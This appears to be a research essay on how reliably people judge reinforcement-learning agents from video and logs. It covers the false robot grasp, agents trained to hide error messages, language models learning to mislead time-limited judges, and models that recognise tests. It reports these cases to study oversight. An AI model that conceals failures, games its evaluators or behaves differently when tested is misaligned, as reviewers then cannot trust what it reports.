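Suppose one clip shows a hand grasping an object and the other shows a hand hovering in front of it, and people can't tell them apart. They will choose each clip about half the time. The formula gives a probability of one half only when the two rewards are equal, so the reward model learns to assign both the same reward. If hovering is easier to learn than grasping, the agent will probably learn it first, and switching to grasping would not increase its reward.

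The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also had little time to notice the difference. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically answered in three to five seconds. They judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience, and the reward model extended their judgments to the rest, so a mistake they made consistently could affect all of training.

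The robot's trick works because a camera discards depth. A simple camera with focal length $f$ places a point at position $(X, Y, Z)$, where $Z$ is its distance from the lens, at

$$(x, y) = \left(\frac{fX}{Z}, \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

Every point on a line through the lens appears at the same spot in the picture, so a hand anywhere on the line between the lens and an object will overlap the object in the picture. Apparent size is a weak clue to the hand's distance, because a hand 90 centimeters from the camera looks only 11 percent larger than it would at one meter.

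OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge. That changed their choices, and in turn the agent's reward.

A second camera to one side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object, and a contact sensor would have recorded no force between them. A second measurement like these works best if it does not affect the reward, because an agent rewarded for contact could learn to touch the object without gripping it.

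### What the agent receives

The viewer's picture can also differ from the agent's input. In Huber, Demmler and colleagues' *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), software cropped each Atari frame to the playing field, which removed the score and the remaining lives, then shrank it and turned it gray before the agent received it. The agent received the current frame together with the previous three, which let it detect movement. A viewer normally watches the same game in color, one frame at a time.

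The viewer and the agent each have information that the other lacks. One of Huber and colleagues' agents played Pac-Man with the game's usual scoring, in which ghosts that have turned blue are worth the most. The agent never receives any color, so someone who watches it chase blue ghosts may wrongly conclude that it has learned to look for blue. It might be using brightness or shape, and the recording cannot show which. But the agent receives exact pixel values, including differences too small or faint for a person to notice. Some experimenters have put hints for an agent into a few pixels.

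Many simulated robots receive no picture. OpenAI's post includes a hand-written reward function for a one-legged robot called Hopper, whose observation is a list of numbers, including its height. An agent like this could still learn to exploit a camera if it received more approval in some positions than in others.

A clip also leaves out what the agent remembers. The evolved animals that alternated between eating and refusing based each choice on what had happened at the previous meal, so a film of one meal would not have shown why they ate or refused. A language-model agent may go straight to a hidden answer because it found the file in an earlier session that the viewer has not seen.

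A recording can also show strange movement without showing the simulator error that caused it. Lehman and colleagues describe swimming creatures, evolved by Karl Sims, that twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator calculated motion approximately, and during fast movement its errors built up and drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. In a later experiment by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for soft robots made of fewer cells, and evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration moved the robots along.

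The decisive event may also happen off screen. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. A replay of only the middle of the board would show a win with no row of five.

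### When hiding something pays

The recording of Sims's creatures hid the cause of their swimming by accident, and they would have swum just as fast if viewers had been able to see it. The robot hand received approval because viewers could not see the gap, and it lost that approval once they could. An inspector can tell accidental concealment from rewarded concealment by asking whether the agent would have received less reward if its evaluators had seen everything. This test doesn't depend on whether the agent intended to deceive anyone.

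How far to trust a viewer's record depends on whether the faults are accidental or hidden. A person who has caught most accidental faults may continue to do so. But when training rewards an agent for hiding faults, METR's warning about penalizing detected cheating applies, and the person's record becomes a poor guide to what they will catch.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics for evaluators who see only part of a rollout. Let $G$ be the true return and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the return that an evaluator infers from the visible part. The *overestimation error* is

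$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

Training on approval maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, not of $G$. Lang and colleagues identify two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than a reference agent, and evaluators overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up true return to stop evaluators from underestimating it. Assuming that the same events always produce the same observations, they prove that if the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, it must do at least one of these things compared with the best policy.

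Their main example is an agent that installs software and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. With invented numbers, suppose an installation succeeds 60 percent of the time and is then worth 10. A failure with a visible error message is worth −10, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −15 because the user can't easily repair it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. A viewer who sees an empty log believes there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure and an 80 percent chance that the agent skipped the installation, so the viewer values an empty log at −3.

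| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 4.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

Training on this viewer's approval produces an agent that hides errors. With these numbers, hiding errors increases approval unless the viewer suspects a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. In small simulations, Lang and colleagues found that agents stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

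Distrusting a log because it shows too little can also cause problems. In the paper's other example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. A viewer who distrusts an empty log trains the agent to produce long, detailed logs that the viewer would rather not read. This is called overjustification. A thorough-looking log may therefore reflect what evaluators rewarded instead of better work.

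### Persuasive answers that were wrong

Unlike Lang and colleagues, who simulated their evaluators, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the family of methods that produced the false grasp. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs within ten minutes each. The judges could read the passages and run the programs.

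| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. Wen and colleagues concluded that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be misled in the same way.

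A detector that reads a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on a model with a planted flaw, but did little better than chance on one whose flaw arose in training. Success at finding planted flaws may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can find flaws that arise in training.

A later critique weakens the claim that ordinary training caused these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all, so it could not check whether an answer was right. Under these conditions, training could reward almost nothing except sounding convincing.

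Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using complete passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, where the software had cut about a third of the prompts. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues argue in a reply included in the same post that such cuts are common in training software and that real evaluators often have no time to check long documents.

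The human measurements still show that people with time limits and the right materials approved many wrong outputs from these models, but the measurements are poor evidence of how often well-built training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

Newer evidence suggests that people need to learn the right answers to judge an unreliable source. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant persuaded people who received no feedback on their answers 81 percent of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48 percent of the time when it argued for a false one. In another part of the experiment, people read hints instead, and those who received feedback reduced their reliance on unhelpful hints from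 29 to 4 percent. Someone who reviews hundreds of logs without learning which verdicts were wrong is in the same position as the people without feedback.

### Behavior that changes under test

A complete recording can still mislead if the agent behaves differently during tests. Charles Ofria met this problem while studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, cope with frequent mutations. To isolate the effect he was studying, he wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured its copying rate. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent did, the system deleted it.

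Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, which the test should have prevented. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognize those inputs and stop copying, so they appeared dead during the test but copied quickly everywhere else. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

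Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the organisms began to vary their behavior, performing the tasks that sped up their copying on some occasions and not others. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Running ten tests would have caught that organism in all but about one in a thousand attempts. But an organism that performed the tasks 5 percent of the time would still pass all ten about 60 percent of the time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each family line as the organisms lived, and deleting any that would have copied faster than their ancestors.

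Language models can also recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether they change their behavior when they recognize a test.

Intervening on a model gives better evidence that recognizing a test affects its behavior. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to express awareness of being tested. The altered model misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. Its good behavior in those scenarios had therefore depended partly on recognizing the test, unless the alteration also changed something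 else that affected its behavior.

It is uncertain how much a model's behavior changes when it believes it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may also behave worse rather than better, because it assumes its actions have no consequences.

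Reading the log for remarks such as "this is a test" will miss many cases of evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that test prompts could be told apart from ordinary ones by the internal activity of six models. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs.

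### Making a more revealing recording

Some of these failures are cheap to prevent if researchers decide what to record before they run the agent.

| What to record or display | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A second camera angle, or lines that show depth | Mistaking overlap for contact | The false grasp |
| A replay with a movable camera | Missing events outside the frame | The distant move in five-in-a-row |
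| Every simulation step, played slowly | Missing very fast movements | Sims's twitching swimmers |
| The reward at each moment | Missing what the agent is paid for | The boat in the lagoon |
| Forces, contacts and other simulator values | Missing faults with no visible sign | The aircraft brakes |
| The agent's own input beside the video | Crediting the agent with information it lacks | Gray Atari frames |
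| Error messages and earlier sessions | Missing hidden failures and remembered tricks | The software installer |
| Episodes from ordinary use | Mistaking test behavior for normal behavior | Ofria's organisms |

Slow playback helps only if the recording contains enough frames. A limb that shakes 30 times a second is in the same position in every frame of a film shot at 30 frames a second, so it looks still at any playback speed. The recorder must capture more than two frames per cycle, or more than 60 a second in this case. Clips should also be long enough to give context. Christiano and colleagues found longer Atari clips easier to compare, and suggested that short, confusing clips may explain why their agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert when it learned from human choices.

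How useful an overlay is depends on the quantity it displays. OpenAI added a bar to its Atari videos showing how much approval the agent expected from a human evaluator. In the video of the false grasp, such a bar would probably have been high, because people had approved of hovering. It would have shown what training rewarded but not whether the hand held anything, which a contact force reading would have shown. A second camera angle also helps automated review, since a single angle can fool a vision-language model too.

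Recording an agent under ordinary conditions is harder before it is in use. Testers can give it real tasks, real file histories and the usual tools, and leave out signs of a test such as invented company names. They can then measure how realistic the tests look by mixing the test transcripts with real ones and asking the model to sort them, as Li and colleagues did. If the model sorts them easily, the tests are not realistic enough. After release, reviewers can compare the test recordings with a random sample of logs from real work.

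## How accurately people judge agents from video

Viewers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete recording. To measure how often they judge correctly, experimenters typically give one agent a deliberate flaw, leave another unchanged, and ask viewers to tell them apart. Most of these experimenters were testing a tool for explaining agents and used plain video or still frames as a baseline, so the evidence about watching is partly a by-product.

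### Breakout agents with hidden hints

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues trained agents to predict an expert player's moves in three Atari games. They added a few pixels at the top of every frame to encode the expert's most probable next move, so an agent could copy the expert by reading those pixels, without learning anything about the game. For the control agents, the same pixels held random values, so those agents had to learn from the game itself. By the end of training, all the agents scored at or above human level on average. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

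They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with a *saliency map*, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most affect the agent's choice of action, and answered again.

| What the students watched | Chose the hint-reader (wrong) | Chose the control agent (right) | Could not tell |
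|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 15 (48.4%) | 11 (35.5%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| Video with saliency map | 8 (25.8%) | 18 (58.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Of the 26 students who chose an agent after the plain video, 15 chose the wrong one. Random guessing would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the result is no evidence that the video helped or misled them.

The students also said what each agent mainly looked at. After watching the plain video, 21 of the 31 mistakenly said that the hint-reader used the ball, a sensible guess because it was copying an expert whose moves depended on the ball. With the saliency map, 21 of the 31 correctly named the hint pixels.

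Every student saw the saliency maps second, so watching the videos twice could explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Students generally wrote that they had changed their answer after seeing the first agent attend to "the green dots." Highlights on the hints were also easy to notice in this experiment because the hints sat apart from the ball, paddle and bricks. A map would help less if both agents looked at the ball but one of them used it badly.

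### A Space Invaders agent that could not see its ship

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a different flaw. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. The researchers trained one agent normally and another with the part of the screen containing the ship hidden. The second agent needed much more training, but their average scores ended up almost equal.

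The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. After playing the game for five minutes, they watched one full episode of each agent. In both episodes the agent dodged every bullet and cleared all the aliens. The researchers told the participants that one agent had a sensor malfunction and asked which one. They then asked what that agent could not see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

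From the videos alone, 36 people picked the flawed agent, 19 picked the normal one and 5 could not tell. Among the 55 who made a choice, 65 percent were right. Coin tosses would do that well less than 2 percent of the time, so some viewers probably noticed a difference. If a share $d$ of them truly detected the flawed agent and the rest guessed, then

$$d + \frac{1-d}{2} = \frac{36}{55}, \qquad d \approx 0.31$$

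Nobody correctly diagnosed the flaw. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 2 chance of picking the right agent and a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right object, which gives a 12.5 percent chance of getting both right. Among sixty random guessers, seven or eight would be correct on average, and the chance that all sixty would be wrong is about 1 in 3,000.

A score this far below chance suggests that people reasoned from what they saw and reached the wrong answer. One participant noticed that the barriers had more damage on the side facing the ship and concluded that the flawed agent could not see them. Viewers may also have assumed that the agent could see the ship, because it is hard to imagine playing well without seeing it.

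### Counterfactual states

Olson and colleagues then gave the participants a second kind of evidence, called *counterfactual states*. A counterfactual state is a scene altered slightly so that the agent would act differently. In one example, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if a single alien were removed. The difference between the two scenes suggests what the agent's choice depended on.

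To draw these pictures, one neural network compresses a game frame into a code that leaves out information about the agent's choice of action. A second network redraws the frame from that code and a chosen action. Given a different action, it draws a similar frame that should lead the agent to take that action. In the pictures for the flawed agent, the ship never moved. A viewer who saw other objects change while the ship stayed put could infer that the ship's position did not affect the agent's actions.

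Half the participants saw these pictures. The other half saw *nearest-neighbor* pictures, which were real frames. For each scene, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. Everyone looked at 20 scenes, 10 for each agent, with the changes highlighted, and marked which objects the agent seemed to notice in each. They then saw a chart of their answers and judged the two agents again.

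| Group | Stage | Right agent | Wrong agent | Could not tell | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | Video only | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Counterfactual states | After the pictures | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Nearest neighbor | Video only | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbor | After the pictures | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Of the participants shown counterfactual states, 90 percent identified the flawed agent and 60 percent diagnosed the flaw. In the nearest-neighbor group, the number who identified the agent fell from 19 to 14, and only 17 percent diagnosed the flaw, close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. These figures are a better guide than the paper's significance tests, which contradict each other. The paper reports the drop from 19 to 14 as a significant improvement in one test and as no significant change in another.

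Extra time and a second attempt are unlikely to explain the gains from counterfactual states, since the nearest-neighbor group had both and did not improve. The pictures that group saw often differed from the original scene in many ways at once. In one picture for the flawed agent, the ship had moved, which hid what viewers needed to notice.

Huber and colleagues later fed pictures made by Olson's method back to the same two agents, and only 17 or 18 percent of the pictures produced the intended action. Most were therefore not true counterfactuals. They still helped people find the flaw, because viewers only needed to notice that one object never changed. They might help less with an agent that sees everything but pursues the wrong goal.

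### From understanding an agent to choosing one

Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual pictures help people identify an agent's strategy. They trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards. The first earned the game's usual points, the second earned reward only for eating power pills, the large pills that turn ghosts blue, and the third earned reward for each step it survived. The researchers kept the answers of 81 people, who saw five important moments from each agent's games and chose up to two of six objects as the most important to its strategy. Participants could score one point per agent, and picking one object at random each time would average 0.5 out of 3.

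People who saw only the original frames and the agent's actions averaged 0.8. Those who also saw counterfactuals averaged 1.18 with Olson's method and 1.65 with Huber's new method. All of them saw still frames instead of video, so the 0.8 does not measure what people learn from watching an agent move.

The participants then chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Better understanding of the agents' strategies did not lead to significantly better choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also score more. This can be wrong in Pac-Man, where an aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts. Someone inspecting an agent can likewise describe its strategy correctly and still misjudge whether it suits the job.

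People's satisfaction was also a poor measure of their understanding. In the first task, people who saw Olson's kind of counterfactual scored higher than those who saw only the original frames, but they were less satisfied, at 3.20 compared with 3.77 on a five-point scale.

### Judging unsafe agents

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about safety. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. An attacker could force it to take harmful actions, and a safety mechanism could counter the attack. Each of 270 people watched three videos. The agent succeeded without an attack in the first, failed under attack in the second, and succeeded under attack with a safety mechanism in the third.

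The participants also received one of three explanations: estimates of reward and risk at particular moments, a graph of the agent's overall strategy, or the graph with the estimates added. They said what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers about the unprotected agent | Correct answers about the protected agent |
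|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph and estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

People understood the unprotected agent less well than the protected one, whichever kind of explanation they were given. Shefin and colleagues suggest that the protected agent was easier to follow because viewers could see its estimated risk rise and then fall after it acted.

The participants also chose which of the two agents they thought was safer, and guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. Across nine groups of 30, the share who chose correctly ranged from 40 to 93 percent. In the lowest-scoring group, only 12 of 30 chose the protected agent, although the group had watched it succeed under attack and the other agent fail.

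Every group received an explanation, so the study cannot show how well people judge safety from video alone. The danger also came from an outside attack, not from an unsafe strategy the agent had learned. An agent with such a strategy may look calm and competent until something goes wrong, and could be harder to recognize as unsafe than one that visibly fails.

### Predicting the next action

Researchers can test how well viewers understand an agent, without planting a flaw in it, by asking them to predict what it will do next. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which the agent always had to attack one of four areas, so a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, predicted each of the agent's 14 decisions and then saw what it did.

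One group saw only the agent's actions and the score. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars like those in Septon and colleagues' study, or both. These explanations appeared after each prediction, so they could help only with later decisions.

Accuracy depended heavily on which of the 14 decisions people were predicting. On four of them, at least 75 percent of the people who saw no explanation predicted correctly. On some others, no group did better than chance. For example, people struggled when the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. People's predictions showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions.

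An experimenter could therefore make viewers' accuracy look high or low by choosing which decisions to include. Average accuracy is a poor measure of understanding unless the decisions represent the situations that matter. Experience with similar games did not prevent the mistakes, since 97 of the 124 participants had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

More explanation did not always help. On three decisions, the people who saw both maps and bars predicted least accurately, and those who saw neither predicted most accurately. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The later journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), describes the mental effort of using both as disproportionately high. Despite predicting poorly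 on those three decisions, the group with both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the group with no explanation.

The agent also had a fault that nobody had planted. During training, random exploration sometimes led it to attack friendly forces, and it learned to expect the resulting losses. After training, it stopped exploring and appeared to attack friendly forces only when it had no other option, but its estimates still included large losses from such attacks. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed this, and all 8 had seen the reward bars.

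Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of a Pac-Man agent's next move overall. Forty people watched short clips of the agent, each ending just before an important turn. Half then saw ordinary screenshots of the final moments, and half saw saliency maps of them. The screenshot group predicted the next move correctly 56.5 percent of the time and the saliency group 58.0 percent. Random guesses would be correct at least 25 percent of the time, and more often where walls blocked some directions.

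### Reading human goals into an agent

Some wrong predictions followed a pattern. In one Pac-Man clip, 75 percent of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left toward a cherry, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. The agent instead continued down toward the ordinary dots. Iyer and colleagues point out that such an agent has no knowledge of the rules and has only learned to maximize reward, though it is tempting to describe it as seeking food and avoiding ghosts.

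Anderson and colleagues recorded a similar mistake. For one decision, 77 percent of participants predicted the agent's action wrongly, typically because they expected it to attack an enemy tank. Some said the tank was the greatest threat to the agent's allies. The agent attacked a different enemy. One participant who predicted this pointed out that destroying a fort earned more points than destroying a tank.

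Experts can also misjudge an agent from video. Greydanus and colleagues watched their Pong agent repeatedly win with a shot that its opponent could not return. They thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. Saliency maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent attended to little besides its own paddle. The researchers concluded that it had instead learned a precise series of moves that worked because the opponent was completely predictable, though this is also an inference.

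Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer while watching an agent learn. They first interviewed nine people, five of whom had some exposure to reinforcement learning. The interviewees watched an agent learn to cross an icy grid with holes. One inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible," although the reward did not include safety. An agent that falls into a hole never reaches the exit, so it can learn to avoid holes without a separate reward for safety.

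In the second part, 34 people watched two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One cleaned a room, and the other, an arm, pushed a box of medicine across a table to within a patient's reach. The researchers told participants each robot's reward. The arm's reward depended on distance and on delivering the box, but some people still thought the arm was trying to place the medicine safely for the patient.

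Hilpert and colleagues give these as examples and do not report how many people inferred a concern for safety. Their questions may also have encouraged such answers, since they asked the interviewees what was going on in the agent's "brain" and asked the second group what goals the robot had, though a few people replied that they saw no goal.

Viewers judged progress more accurately than they judged goals. In the second part, their estimates of how much of the task each robot had learned rose as training went on. They rated the cleaning robot as learning faster at first and the arm as learning faster later, which matched the robots' actual rewards. But these robots' rewards rose as they got better at the intended task. A robot getting better at an exploit might have given the same impression of progress.

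The habit of reading human goals into behavior misleads viewers most when the intended task and the rewarded behavior look alike. Someone who watched the coin agent before the coin was moved would naturally have said that it wanted the coin. In other cases the habit could help, because a viewer who expects a boat to race will notice when it doesn't.

The interviews also suggest that showing training in short clips is an easy way to get more observations from viewers. People who watched the training in six short clips made about three times as many observations as people who watched it in two long videos. Hilpert and colleagues did not test whether the additional observations were accurate.

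### Why the results may not carry over to real inspections

The two studies with planted flaws used faults that were unusually hard to see. Olson and colleagues first tried more obvious ones. An agent that could not see half the screen played only in the other half, and an agent that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. They instead used an agent that could not see its ship, because people could not identify it just by watching. The 60 percent who picked the right agent were therefore judging a flaw chosen for being hard to spot. Published lists of exploits favor faults that are easy to see, so neither kind of evidence gives the detection rate for an ordinary mix of faults.

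Both planted flaws also affected what information the agent used while barely changing how it played. Reward hacking often changes what the agent does, as with the boat in the lagoon, so viewers may find it easier to spot. The false grasp is closer to the planted flaws because it looked like a real grasp on film.

In other ways, the experiments made the viewer's job easier than a real inspection would. Olson's participants knew that exactly one of the two agents had a fault, and that it was in the sensors. An inspector usually has one agent and no guarantee that anything is wrong with it. Suppose that one agent in ten has a flaw like the missing ship, and that a viewer detects it 31 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the viewer reports nothing, the chance that the agent is flawed is still

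$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.69}{0.1 \times 0.69 + 0.9} \approx 0.07$$

The viewing has reduced the risk only from 10 to about 7 percent. False alarms would make the viewer's verdict less informative still.

Both studies also used few agents. Greydanus's students judged one pair of agents, and Olson's participants judged one episode from each of two agents. More viewers would have made the results for those videos more precise, but would have revealed little about other agents or episodes. The apparent detection rate of 31 percent might reflect a chance difference between Olson's two recordings.

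Most of the viewers were lay people, and experts might do better. The geologist who rejected the evolved rock layouts immediately saw what the experimenters had missed. But Greydanus and colleagues knew exactly how their agents differed and still could not tell them apart by watching.

### Testing experts on real exploits

A study of how well professionals detect reward hacking in recordings would need to recruit people who train or audit agents. They should have their usual tools, including the reward function, slow playback and the option to request more episodes. Having lay viewers judge the same recordings would show how much expertise adds.

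The study should include agents whose exploits arose during training. Researchers could train many agents in environments with known loopholes and use a measurement hidden from the viewers to determine which agents had exploited them. They should keep both obvious and subtle exploits. Each agent should come from a separate training run, and most should be sound, so that the study also measures false alarms. If each agent with an exploit were judged once, the study would need about 100 such agents to estimate a detection rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence.

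Different groups of viewers should see the scores alone, the videos alone, or both. Comparing the groups would show what watching adds to the scores, without the order effect in Greydanus's survey. Viewers should describe anything that seems wrong in their own words before they see a list of possible faults, because the list is a hint.

A study that also asks for predictions should include decisions where the intended task and the exploit call for different actions. Scoring the answers is harder when the agent has many options. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people predict an agent's moves in a four-in-a-row game with 36 squares. A random guess on an empty board would be right less than 3 percent of the time, and a right-or-wrong score would treat a near miss the same as a wild guess. The researchers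 therefore give partial credit based on how highly the agent rated the predicted move.

Partial credit could hide viewers' mistakes in a study of exploits. If an agent rates a legitimate move almost as highly as an exploit, a viewer who wrongly predicts the legitimate move would receive nearly full marks. For those decisions, the researchers should also record whether the viewer predicted the exploit.

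## Testing an explanation that a video suggests

Many of the viewers who misjudged agents saw correctly what the agent did but explained it incorrectly. A wrong explanation can fit every recording a viewer has watched, so watching more may not expose it. To test an explanation, an inspector has to change the agent's situation so that the explanation and a rival one predict different behavior.

### Why more video may not reveal the goal

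*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to work backward from behavior to the reward that the behavior maximizes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ if, in every state $s$, no other action $a$ would lead to a higher expected return than the one the policy chooses:

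$$Q_R^{\pi}(s, \pi(s)) \geq Q_R^{\pi}(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

These conditions are inequalities, so many rewards can satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any policy, because every action is then equally good. Doubling a reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

Zero and doubled rewards are mathematical curiosities, but some of the other candidates matter to an inspector. Suppose every level of a game has a coin at its right-hand end. One reward pays for touching the coin and another pays for reaching the end. In these levels, any rollout $\tau$ that earns one also earns the other:

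$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau) = R_{\text{end}}(\tau)$$

The same policy is optimal for both, and a thousand more videos of it would not tell them apart.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward. If an agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied, observing it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This result concerns ideal agents that maximize a fixed reward, and a trained network may not maximize any simple reward. Even so, an inspector learns more from a few rollouts under new conditions than from many under the old ones.

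### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues ran this test in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, so the agents had to learn general skills, but the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points.

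The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment. Across 50,000 levels with the coin moved, their agent collected it 59.13 percent of the time. A simple program that moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking, collected it 55.50 percent of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's rate is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think its small advantage may come from avoiding hazards better. In one recording, the agent jumps repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

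A viewer who watched five of these episodes would have about a 7 percent chance of seeing the agent collect the coin in all five, and would usually see it collect the coin in some. So besides moving the coin, the inspector needs to know how often an agent that ignores the coin would touch it by accident.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the right observations can separate two explanations. Suppose a coin-seeking agent skips a reachable coin 5 percent of the time, through clumsiness, and an end-seeking agent skips it 70 percent of the time. If a viewer watches three episodes and the agent skips the coin in all of them, the evidence favors end-seeking by

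$$\left(\frac{0.70}{0.05}\right)^3 = 14^3 = 2{,}744 \text{ to } 1$$

Even a viewer who began by thinking coin-seeking 100 times as likely as end-seeking should now favor end-seeking by about 27 to 1. Videos from the original levels would not have changed that viewer's odds, however many the viewer watched, because both explanations predict those videos equally well, so each one multiplies the odds by 1.

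The calculation must include every episode watched. If the three skips came from a set of 20 episodes and the agent took the coin in the other 17, the full set would favor coin-seeking by about 118,000 to 1 under the same assumptions. Someone who saw only a clip of the three skips would reach the opposite conclusion.

The calculation also compares only explanations that someone has thought of. For example, the agent might seek coins but recognize them only beside a wall, so it would skip the moved coin just as an end-seeker does. Putting a wall next to the moved coin would help distinguish these two explanations.

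Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned "move right" or "move to the wall", since either would explain why it runs to the end of a level. They built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. With no stops in 114 cases, the rate at which it stops at the wall is probably below 3/114, or 2.6 percent.

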